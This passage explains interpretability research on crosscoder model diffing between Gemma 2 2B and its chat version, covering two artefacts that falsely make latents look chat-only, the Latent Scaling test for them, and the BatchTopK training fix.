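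The other cause, *Latent Decoupling*, can occur even when the concept is no weaker in the base model. A crosscoder can represent a concept with one shared latent, which adds λf(‖d_chat‖ + ‖d_base‖) to the penalty, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together, which add λf‖d_chat‖ and λf‖d_base‖. The total is the same, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared latent, although splitting it raises L0. Duplicate latents in an ordinary SAE likewise leave the penalty unchanged.

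Weighting by the combined length would discourage both problems, at least in these simple cases. A small base column would add almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty wouldn't push it to exactly zero. A shared latent would also incur a smaller penalty than two separate ones. But columns would rarely reach zero even for concepts specific to one model, which would blur the distinction between shared and model-specific latents.

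### Testing for the artefacts

Minder and colleagues' test, *Latent Scaling*, asks how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. It takes the latent's chat contribution on each input, f d_chat, and finds the single factor β that brings β f d_chat closest to the base activation h_base over the whole dataset. This is a least-squares problem with the solution

β_base = Σ f (d_chat · h_base) / Σ f²‖d_chat‖²,

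where the sums run over inputs. The same calculation with the chat activations gives β_chat. If the ratio β_base/β_chat is near zero, the latent is specific to the chat model, and if it is near one, the latent is equally present in both.

Repeating the calculation on two parts of the base model's activations, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, can show why a latent falsely appears to be chat-only. If the latent explains the error, this points to Complete Shrinkage. If it explains the reconstruction, other latents must be representing the concept in the base model, which points to Latent Decoupling.

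They applied the test to crosscoders on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the reconstruction error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The crosscoder also contained pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose columns pointed in the same direction, as Latent Decoupling predicts. Similar problems appeared in L1 crosscoders that other researchers had trained independently.

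Minder and colleagues address these problems with *BatchTopK*, which keeps the nk largest values across a batch of n inputs, so an average of k latents are active on each input. They rank latents by f(‖d_chat‖ + ‖d_base‖), which extends Llama Scope's ranking to two decoder columns. No penalty shortens the base column, so Complete Shrinkage has no obvious cause. Splitting a shared latent in two uses two of the nk places instead of one, which discourages Latent Decoupling.

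When both crosscoders had an L0 of 100, most of the chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. To match the number of latents from the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. More of these passed than of the L1 latents at every threshold tried. BatchTopK also did better on chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 models and on models trained by reinforcement learning.

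The researchers also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the remaining gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. On the first nine tokens of a response, adding every latent closed 78% of the gap for both crosscoders. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the other half, but ranking the latents by Latent Scaling instead identified the important ones.

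The two crosscoders had therefore captured about the same amount of the difference between the models, but column length was useful for finding it only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The false latents are thus more a problem for interpretation than for reconstruction. They may also be harder to understand, since among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, those most affected by the two artefacts had significantly lower automated interpretability scores. This may partly explain why Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things.

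Even with BatchTopK, Δ doesn't fully measure what training changed. Over full responses, the crosscoders' reconstruction error on the chat activations closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. Minder and colleagues also studied only small models at their middle layers. Even a correct Δ can't show whether the chat model learned a new concept or now activates an existing one on different inputs.
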